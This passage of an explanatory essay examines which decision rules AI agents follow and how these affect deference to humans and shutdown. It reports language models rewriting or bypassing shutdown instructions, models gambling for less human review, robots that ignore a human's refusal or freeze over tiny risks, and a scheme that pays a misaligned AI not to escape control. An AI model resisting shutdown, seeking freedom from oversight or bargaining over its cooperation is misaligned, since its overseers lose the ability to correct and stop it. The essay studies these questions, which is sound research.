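Their remedy is to let her say that she can't rank the options, and to have the robot learn a separate utility for each of her concerns. If she is rational, no other option then beats deferring on every concern. This is weaker than the original result, because there may also be no option that beats acting without asking on every concern. In the model, the human keeps things as they are unless the new option is clearly better. So if Rob knows Alice's two utilities and asks about the expensive hotel, she keeps the cheap one, which is worth 0 for both comfort and money. If Rob books the expensive one without asking, it is worth 10 for comfort and −8 for money. Neither asking nor booking is better for both comfort and money, so Rob may do either. Designers would have to add an instruction to ask whenever the rule permits it, as with Bradley and Steele's rule for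 sets of probabilities.

### Putting the shutdown instruction first

To model shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues pair each task the robot might do with a setting, "running" or "off". They want the robot never to block a shutdown that the human has ordered, and never to cause one that she hasn't. They also want its preferences over settings to be independent of its preferences over tasks, since an emergency stop should mean the same whatever the robot is doing. A standard theorem then implies that its utility is a sum:

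$$u(\text{setting}) + v(\text{task})$$

The values the robot assigns to the two settings, "running" and "off", must depend on the human's command, for example through a bonus γ for whichever setting she has ordered. If "running" were always worth more, the robot would have a reason to keep running when she tells it to stop, and if "off" were always worth more, it would have a reason to shut down when she wants it to carry on.

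The bonus has to be larger than anything the robot could gain on its tasks by disobeying. If disobedience can bring in up to 10 per task, a bonus of 25 is enough for two tasks but not for three. A long enough list of tasks will outweigh any finite bonus. An infinite bonus would make the robot useless, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 10, and the robot could no longer tell a good way of doing its task from a bad one.

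A lexicographic utility avoids both problems. The robot ranks its options first by whether they match the human's command, and uses the tasks only to break ties. No number of tasks can outweigh the command, and the robot still picks the best task among the options that obey it. Benavoli and colleagues advise designers to build in this priority and let the robot learn only the values of tasks. If the training data didn't record what the human had ordered, the robot would learn to favour whichever setting people had chosen more often.

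Unlike the neutral agent, a lexicographic robot satisfies independence. Good's proof still works if each contribution to expected utility is a list of numbers, because adding the same list to two others doesn't change which of those two ranks higher. Strict priority therefore gives a robot no reason to avoid information as such.

But a "no" from Alice is a command as well as information. Suppose Rob puts obedience first and Alice errs 2% of the time about Neth's hotel. If Rob asks, it will obey her answer, which makes asking worth 39.68. If Rob books without asking, it disobeys no one, because Alice hasn't said anything. The two options tie on obedience, and booking is worth 40, so Rob books without asking. Giving obedience strict priority makes Rob follow an answer that an expected-utility maximiser would overrule, but it doesn't give Rob a reason to ask.

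### Rewarding the robot for asking

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, closes this gap by making deference itself the top value. "Corrigible" is Soares and colleagues' word for a system that lets people correct it. Nayebi's agent has five values, in this order:

1. deferring, which scores +1 if the agent waits for the human and −1 if it acts or switches itself off
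2. keeping the chance that the off switch works as it was
3. saying only true things
4. avoiding steps that close off future options
5. doing its task well

In Nayebi's one-round version of Garber and colleagues' partially observable game, the assistant can also send messages and the human's answer is binding. Nayebi proves that the assistant's best policy is always to wait for the human, leave the switch intact, tell the truth and avoid irreversible steps, and to do the task as well as those requirements allow.

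Nayebi calls the utility lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum with finite weights. Finite weights are enough because the value of the task is bounded. If that value lies between −10 and 10, the weights can be 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1. Waiting then beats acting by 86 on the first value and loses nothing on the second. Acting could make up at most 44 on truthfulness, 21 on caution and 20 on the task, or 85 in all. Such an agent satisfies continuity and the other axioms of expected utility, and it defers because its designers have made asking valuable in itself.

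The theorem holds however often the human errs and whatever she knows, so deferring can lead to worse results. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, an assistant that always asks achieves 1 on average instead of 1.75. In Neth's hotel example, if Alice errs 2% of the time, always asking her leaves her 0.32 worse off. These losses are small compared with the benefit of control, but they will be larger when the human understands the robot's plans less well.

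Nayebi also proves that corrigibility doesn't guarantee good results. An agent can defer perfectly and still do harm if the human approves bad plans. To show that the human doesn't lose on average, Nayebi has to assume that the human stops the agent whenever stopping is better than going ahead, given what the human knows, and that stopping is not harmful in itself.

Real agents would learn these five values imperfectly. For the one-round game, Nayebi shows that the chance of failure is at most a constant multiplied by the total error. With the weights above, the constant can be about 2.3, so an error of 0.01 allows failures up to 2.3% of the time. But the error is measured where it is largest, so a single unusual situation in which the agent badly misjudges its values makes the guarantee worthless. Another theorem bounds the chance of failure in terms of average squared error for agents that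 act over many steps and create other agents.

No general test can show that an agent will stay safe after someone has tampered with it. Nayebi proves this using the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop and which no algorithm can solve in every case. But an efficient randomised check is possible over a fixed number of steps.

### A one-in-a-trillion effect on the switch

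A well-known drawback of strict priority is that lower-ranked values rarely affect the choice. Suppose Rob's top value is the probability that its off switch works, and Alice asks Rob to drive a truckload of vaccine to a town with an epidemic. The truck's vibration has a one-in-a-trillion chance of damaging the switch, and staying parked carries no such risk, so Rob stays parked, however many people the vaccine would save. Almost anything Rob does will slightly change the probability that the switch works, so its options will hardly ever tie on the top value, and Alice's wishes count only when they do. Rob would also spend any amount of her money to make the switch a trillionth more reliable.

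Benavoli and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a robot that puts "do not kill" first refuses to drive out for coffee because any drive might kill someone. They reply that a shutdown command is easier to handle than a rule against killing because it is clear and people can prepare for its effects, for instance by having a pilot ready when the autopilot is switched off. This reply addresses vague commands and the dangers of stopping, but not tiny probabilities, which their model leaves out by letting the robot choose with certainty whether to obey.

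That choice suggests a solution, which is to rank options by whether the robot obeys rather than by how likely the switch is to work. Rob can then deliver the vaccine, because driving the truck disobeys no command. However, the priority no longer applies to damage Rob does to the switch before anyone has given a command, even if Rob could easily have avoided it.

Designers could instead tell Rob to treat very small differences as ties. If Rob ignores any effect below one in a million, the vaccine gets through. But after two million actions that each carry a one-in-two-million risk of breaking the switch, the chance that it still works is about 37%, even though the rule let Rob ignore each of those risks. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to the total risk since Rob started, and once the total reached the limit, the original problem would return.

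Finite weights avoid the paralysis. With a weight of 30 on the switch, as in the figures for Nayebi's agent, a one-in-a-trillion risk to the switch subtracts only 0.00000000003 from the weighted total, so almost any benefit outweighs it. But a benefit of 3 can also offset a ten-percentage-point drop in the chance that the switch works, if none of the other values is affected. This trade can't arise in Nayebi's one-round game, where waiting leaves the switch as it was, but a robot with more ways to act could face it.

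Thornley's neutral agent would also deliver the vaccine, because it ignores the probability of shutdown. For the same reason, it would never use any resources to repair a broken switch, whereas a robot whose first priority was the switch would repair it before doing anything else.

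## Which decision rules AI agents are likely to follow

Thornley, in designing neutral agents, and Nayebi, in designing deferring ones, each decided what an AI should do and then looked for preferences that would make it do so. Most AI systems instead acquire their decision rules from training that has other purposes, so the rules they follow may not be the ones that look best in theory.

### Pressure towards expected utility

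Artificial agents are usually designed to maximise expected utility. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma describes how designers write down an objective function, which sets how much each goal counts, and then program or train the agent to maximise the function's expected value. For a self-driving car, the objective function might combine speed, fuel use and accidents.

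Training of this kind favours whatever earns the most on average. Suppose designers let Rob practise on a million bookings like the one in Neth's example and reward it each time with Alice's utility. If Alice errs 2% of the time and her answer is binding, asking earns 39.68 per booking and booking at once earns 40, so training will gradually teach Rob not to ask. Nobody has to program expected utility into Rob. But training rewards only what Rob does in the practice cases, and many rules could produce the same choices there but different ones elsewhere.

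Omohundro and Yudkowsky both made versions of a general argument that advanced AI will end up maximising expected utility however people build it. According to this argument, an agent that violates one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms will accept some series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. Developers and competitors will work hard to make AI systems capable, and an agent that accepts such trades isn't very capable. So, on this argument, advanced systems will satisfy the axioms, and by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem they will then act as if they maximised expected utility.

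The ticket lottery shows how such trades work against an agent that violates independence. Take an agent with $r(x) = x^2$ that values every dollar equally and judges each offer on its own. It holds L2, which pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,000 dollars on tickets 2 to 11 and 1,000 dollars on the rest. You offer to swap this for L1, a sure 1,000 dollars, for a fee of 5 dollars. The agent scores L2 at 990.1 and L1 at 1,000, so it pays. Then you tell it whether its ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, the agent now prefers L2 and pays you another 5 dollars to swap back. If it isn't, both lotteries pay 1,000 dollars. The agent ends up with what L2 would have paid, minus 5 or 10 dollars.

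Neth sets this argument aside, citing a 2023 criticism of it by the philosopher Adam Bales. One gap in the argument is that nobody has found a series of trades that makes an agent lose for certain because it violates the continuity axiom. The closest known case is an agent that pays a penny to remove a 10% risk of some disaster and would pay the same to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. That may be foolish, but the agent does get a lower risk for its penny. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a robot with strict priorities.

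The pressure on AI agents to satisfy the other axioms may be weaker than it looks. A company board that decides by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even if each member's own preferences are transitive. Yet boards that vote survive in competitive markets. To exploit an AI's preferences when they violate the axioms, someone has to know what they are and have the right things to trade. Even then, a fraudster might find it easier to lie to the AI, and lying works just as well on an expected-utility maximiser.

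Consistency also has drawbacks. Calculating expected utilities is computationally intractable for an agent that describes the world in fine detail, and the work of making an AI consistent could instead go into teaching it something more useful. Bales ends with a weaker claim, that these pressures will push AI systems some way towards maximizing expected utility, especially in situations they often face.

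An agent can also protect itself from the ticket trades without maximising expected utility. A sophisticated chooser would foresee the second trade and refuse the first, and a resolute one would buy L1 and keep it. Competition could therefore produce AIs that stick to their plans as easily as AIs that maximise expected utility. That would have a drawback as well as benefits in the off-switch game, because a robot that sticks to its plan may go ahead after the human says no.

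Even if the argument succeeded, we would learn little from it about off switches. An agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back may have circular preferences, or it may just like different food at different times. With enough freedom in choosing the utility function, we can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility, including both disabling an off switch and leaving it alone. The 2017 theorem relies on the robot's utility being the same as the human's, and the threat of exploitation does nothing to make them the same.

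### Training on the worst cases

Training with human feedback normally raises the average score of a language model's responses. Some developers already use risk-averse versions that instead raise the conditional value at risk, which is the average score in the worst cases, because a rare harmful response can do great damage. Earlier methods fixed the level of caution during training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that lets users choose the level each time they run it.

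How this affects deference depends on where in the process the rule applies. Take the earlier example in which a human approves an action with probability 0.9, in which case it is worth +3, and otherwise rejects it, in which case it is equally likely to be worth +2 or −1. The robot can still act if she rejects it. Suppose designers train the robot to maximise the average of the worst 10% of outcomes, counted over whole episodes from the question to the result. If the robot acts whatever she answers, half of its worst 10% of outcomes are +2 and half are −1, for an average of 0.5. If it acts only when she approves, its worst 10% are all 0. Training therefore produces a robot that acts even when she rejects the action.

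A robot that reapplied the same measure after hearing the no would calculate a worst tenth of −1 and stop. Foreseeing this, it would prefer not to ask. The information aversion Neth warns about therefore arises only in a robot that recalculates at each step. Training over whole episodes produces a resolute robot, which has no reason to avoid asking but may ignore the answer. Training that raises a policy's lowest average score over a set of possible environments, which is maxmin expected utility applied to the whole policy, has the same result.

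### Copying the user's attitude to risk

An AI that acts for somebody may need to treat risk as that person would. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report funded by OpenAI, gives the example of Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner. Both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. The fashionable one takes no reservations, and they agree that the chance of getting a table is about 50%. Nate takes the chance and Kate books the mediocre restaurant. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds would treat them alike, and Kate could reasonably object if it took the chance for her.

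Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to think about such an assistant. A *proxy agent* represents its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An *off-the-shelf tool* is meant to get good results, so its developers should set its attitude to risk or at least limit the range. They prefer to treat Kate's caution as separate from her utilities, as Buchak does, so a faithful proxy for Kate would not maximise expected utility.

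Copying people in this way would also copy the problems of their decision rules. For example, if Rob adopts the preferences that Allais described, Wakker's argument implies that a sophisticated Rob will sometimes refuse free information. Rob would also need different rules for different owners. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested people's choices and found considerable differences between individuals, with more scope for alternatives to expected utility when the probabilities are unknown than when they are known. Rob also can't simply ask Alice what she would do in an imaginary case, because, as Clatterbuck and colleagues point out, hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones.

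Thoma asks whose attitude to risk an AI should copy. In her example, an automated rescue centre can send its team to one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, and has a 50% chance of saving three people at the second but will otherwise save nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma finds nothing irrational or immoral in that. If the centre stands in for the person who used to make such decisions, perhaps it should choose the same way. But its designer is deciding many rescues at once. Over 100 independent cases, always taking the gamble saves 150 people on average, and the chance of saving fewer than the 100 people the certain rescues would save is below 0.5%. So an AI that stands in for its designer, or for a regulator, should be neutral towards risk in each case.

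This reasoning counts against Rob asking Alice. Suppose Alice errs 1.5% of the time about Neth's hotel and her answer is binding. A cautious Rob with $r(x) = x^2$ asks her, but a Rob that maximises expected utility doesn't. A company that sells a million Robs would calculate that asking lowers its customers' utility by 0.115 each on average, and over a million independent bookings the average loss would almost certainly be about that size.

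However, a million copies of one program make the same mistakes, so their bookings are not independent, as Thoma's example requires them to be. If the company has misjudged people's tastes and the hotels are really like Russell's, every copy that books without asking gives up about 7.6 per booking. A one-in-67 chance of such a misjudgement is enough to make asking the better policy. The company can reach this conclusion by maximising expected utility if its probabilities include the chance that it is wrong about everybody at once.

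### Caution that stays within expected utility

A different kind of caution leaves the decision rule alone. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill propose training AIs so that money, computing power and other resources matter less to them the more they have. They recommend aiming for the utility function

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth and α sets how cautious it is. With α at 0.01 per dollar, the AI prefers a sure 40 dollars to a coin flip for 100, but it prefers the flip to a sure 37.

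The purpose is to make an AI that doesn't share our goals willing to cooperate for a small payment. Suppose such an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of escaping human control if it rebels, and a 51% chance that people will pay it as promised if it cooperates. On this scale even the whole universe is worth no more than 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5, and a payment of about $394 makes cooperating worth more. If the AI puts the chance of payment at 90%, about $81 is enough. An AI that valued each dollar equally would want more than half the universe, even if it trusted people completely.

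No payment works if the AI is more confident that it would win than that it would be paid, as a very powerful AI might be. Too much caution is also a problem, because an AI with a much larger α would rather have a 99% chance of stealing 10 dollars than a 51% chance of earning 394 dollars.

Forethought's AI still maximizes expected utility. Its caution comes from its utility function, it uses probabilities in the ordinary way, and it satisfies all four axioms. A risk-weighted agent's caution comes from the function $r$, and it violates independence. Both agents take the sure 1,000 dollars when offered L1 and L2, so that choice alone doesn't distinguish them. They choose differently when tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing. The agent with $r(x) = x^2$ then switches to the ten tickets that pay 2,000 dollars, whereas Forethought's AI stays with the eleven that pay 1,000, because 2,000 dollars is hardly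 worth more to it than 1,000. Forethought's AI makes the same choice before and after it learns whether its ticket is among the first eleven, so it has no reason to avoid finding out.

The two kinds of caution also differ when choices repeat. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure 4,000 dollars and a hundred coin flips that each pay 100 dollars on heads. The flips pay 5,000 on average and beat 4,000 about 97% of the time. An agent with $r(x) = x^2$ would take a sure 40 dollars over a single flip, but it values the series at about 4,700 and takes the flips. Forethought's AI values the series at a hundred times the value of one flip, or about 3,800, so it takes the sure 4,000.

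A risk-weighted AI might therefore come to behave almost like an expected-utility maximiser if it treated its decisions, or those of all its copies, as one long series. Forethought argues that the utility function it proposes is more stable because this reasoning would not change the behaviour of an AI that had it. In the example, however, that stability means the AI turns down a nearly certain gain.

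But if such an AI doesn't share Alice's goals, the 2017 theorem doesn't apply, and whether the AI lets her stop it depends on the payment.

Training can produce a rough approximation of this utility function. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote a first-person description of a risk-averse character and gave it to copies of four open models, two from the Qwen family and two from the Gemma family. They trained each original model to respond as its copy would in open-ended situations, such as planning a budget or handling an emergency. They then tested the trained models on explicit gambles, a kind of problem that the training had not included.

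The best Qwen models picked the option that the utility function favours 90% and 95% of the time on new versions of the test, such as one where the model had to act through a software tool. Qwen models that had learned from worked examples did so only 46% to 57% of the time. With the Gemma models, worked examples did as well or better.

One side effect was that the larger Gemma model became too cautious and got every borderline gamble wrong. Another was that all four models became more inclined to prefer a small reward soon to a larger one later. Thornley links this kind of impatience to weaker resistance to shutdown. Dhoot and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and others in which the caution that models learned on small gambles carried over only partly to astronomically large ones. Forethought's proposal depends on such caution carrying over, because nobody can train an AI on real opportunities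 to take over the world.

### How language models choose between gambles

Many recent models maximise expected value without special training when they are given a gamble with stated probabilities and payoffs. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15 tokens, and measured the guaranteed amount at which each model switched to taking it. GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, which is as close to risk-neutral as the test can register.

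The older models could do the arithmetic too. Mikaelson and colleagues looked at 13,538 answers in which a model passed up the higher average. Most of the models had worked out an average in at least 93% of these answers, seldom making a mistake, but then chose based on details of the story instead. Newer models focus less on the story. When models chose the higher average, the share of answers that never discussed the situation rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

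Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is an exception, valuing the gamble at 9.1 tokens when the tokens were for itself and at 8.0 when they were for a person. Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed a larger gap, 9.6 against 7.8. These models already act a little like Clatterbuck and colleagues' proxy agents, while GPT-5.6 gave the same answer whoever stood to benefit. Opus 5 was also less consistent than GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Its switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time, while theirs stayed the same.

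Mikaelson and colleagues warn that their method cannot separate a model's attitude to risk from the shape of its utility function. For example, GPT-4.1's figure of 7.6 fits both a risk-weighted agent with $r(x) = x^{1.4}$ that values every token equally and an expected-utility maximiser with a utility function like Forethought's and an α of about 0.05 per token. Of the two, only the risk-weighted agent will sometimes refuse free information.

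Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of a gamble's average value for certainty when that value was 10 dollars, and about 15% when it was 10 million. An agent that valued every dollar equally and used a fixed weighting function would give up the same percentage at every level. An agent with a utility function like Forethought's that gave up 5% at 10 dollars would give up about 50% at 10 million, because it would value that gamble at barely more than its worst outcome. Neither rule fits the results, but a different utility function might, and so might imitation of people, who also tend to become more cautious as the stakes rise.

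Allais's pair of choices could distinguish risk weighting from a curved utility function, because no utility function lets an expected utility maximiser prefer the safer option in one choice and the riskier option in the other. Some researchers do test language models for independence. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), for example, prompts the model to act as an agent that maximises money, so a good score shows that the model can follow that instruction but doesn't show whether it would satisfy independence without it.

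*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports language models' choices between investment portfolios. Most models satisfied completeness almost perfectly, and all of them respected stochastic dominance, meaning they didn't choose a portfolio with uniformly worse chances. The models did worst on the requirement that a preference between two options shouldn't depend on what else is on offer, which Thornley's theorems also assume. The largest violations came from models that tend to pick whichever option has a certain label or position, so these violations look more like an effect of how the options were presented than like minimax regret.

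A more direct test would let a model choose whether to decide at once or first get an answer to a question without penalty. Mikaelson and colleagues state all the odds in advance, so the model has nothing to ask about.

### Choices about oversight and shutdown

In one of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, the model chooses between making a fixed share of its decisions without human review and taking a gamble in which that share is equally likely to be 80% or 10%. Opus 5 accepted a fixed share of 14%, explaining that it didn't value independence for its own sake and that oversight catches errors it might miss. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol were offered a fixed 34%. Both calculated that the gamble averaged 45% and took it.

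All three models could be maximising expected utility here. Gemini and GPT-5.6 treated independence as the thing to maximise, and Opus 5 did not. The disagreement is about which outcomes are valuable, and changing the decision rule would not settle it.

Shutdown tests have the same limitation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which a language model had three tasks to complete and was warned during the first that starting the next would lead to its shutdown. Some models allowed the shutdown. Others, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes rewrote or bypassed the shutdown instruction and kept working. Most models resisted more often when the order to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the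 user's message, although the system prompt is supposed to take precedence.

The experiment shows that models can fail to let people stop them, but it can't show which decision rule they follow. The model knows what will happen whether it leaves the instruction alone or rewrites it, and without uncertainty, an expected-utility maximiser, a risk-weighted agent and a maxmin agent with the same values all make the same choice. A model with strict priorities would also resist if finishing its tasks ranked first. To tell the rules apart, an experiment would have to vary probabilities, such as the chance that resisting works or that the shutdown order is a mistake.

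The effect of the prompt's position makes it unclear whether these models follow a decision rule at all. Neth assumes for the sake of argument that AI agents do, but grants that nothing in the transformer, the design behind most language models, obviously corresponds to one. Mikaelson and colleagues found that models sometimes change procedure with the situation. When a low outcome had a stated consequence, such as the closing of a bridge, some models refused to risk it however the researchers reworded the prompt. When the prompt didn't make clear whether to maximise a number or be cautious, small changes in wording altered the choice. None of the decision rules economists study depends on the order in which options are described, but Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer the question about human review 89% of the time if the prompt described the gamble first, and 1% of the time if it described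 the fixed share first.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth sees a general difficulty in proving that AI will be safe. A proof that an AI always defers has to assume something about how the AI decides and what it can learn. Strong assumptions, like those of the 2017 theorem, yield an interesting guarantee that may apply to very few AIs, and weakening them to cover many AIs leaves little that can be proved. Neth allows that some assumptions may cover nearly every plausible AI and still prove something worth having, but thinks we know too little about future AI to count on finding them.

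The dilemma is less severe than this suggests if we consider only the decision rule. Respect for dominance is a weak assumption that language models seem to meet, and it is enough to permit deference to a human who never errs. The assumption that the human never errs is much harder to relax, because without it even an expected-utility maximiser may bypass her.

Neth does not think deference in almost every case is enough, because a single failure could be irreversible. Neth argues that anyone who expects failures to be extremely rare should explain why AIs are very likely to maximise expected utility, to be certain that they will update correctly, and to have perfect access to what people prefer. Results from Mikaelson and colleagues lend some support to the first assumption, for gambles with stated odds, but don't address the other two.

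### The rules that matter most

AI agents are more likely to approximate expected utility than any other decision rule. Training on average reward favours it, several recent models apply it to numerical choices without being told to, and Forethought's cautious AIs would also follow it. For such agents, deference depends mostly on whether they want what the human wants, how sure they are of their plans, and how often they expect the human to be wrong.

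Strict priorities seem the most likely departure from expected utility. Developers already rank some instructions above others, and some models treat a stated limit as absolute. The shutdown experiment shows that models don't always follow this ranking. Even when they do, a robot that puts obedience first may act before anyone gives it an order.

Risk weighting deserves attention because developers already use conditional value at risk in training, and because an AI that copies its owner may copy the preferences seen in the Allais paradox, which violate expected utility. If the AI learns the rule from training over whole tasks, the risk that it will ask a human and then ignore the answer is a greater concern than the risk that it will avoid asking.

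AI agents are less likely to use sets of probabilities soon, because these appear mainly in designs for idealised agents. An assistant that imitates people's dislike of unknown odds might still behave as if it used them. Incomplete preferences are the least likely to arise by accident. Current models nearly always give a definite answer, so designers would have to deliberately train agents to lack some preferences, and Thornley's experiment did this only with very simple agents.

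An AI is at least as likely to have no single rule. It might calculate an average when Alice's request contains prices and percentages, and refuse to take any chance when the request mentions a limit on her credit card. Whether it asked her before booking the hotel could then depend on how she phrased the request.
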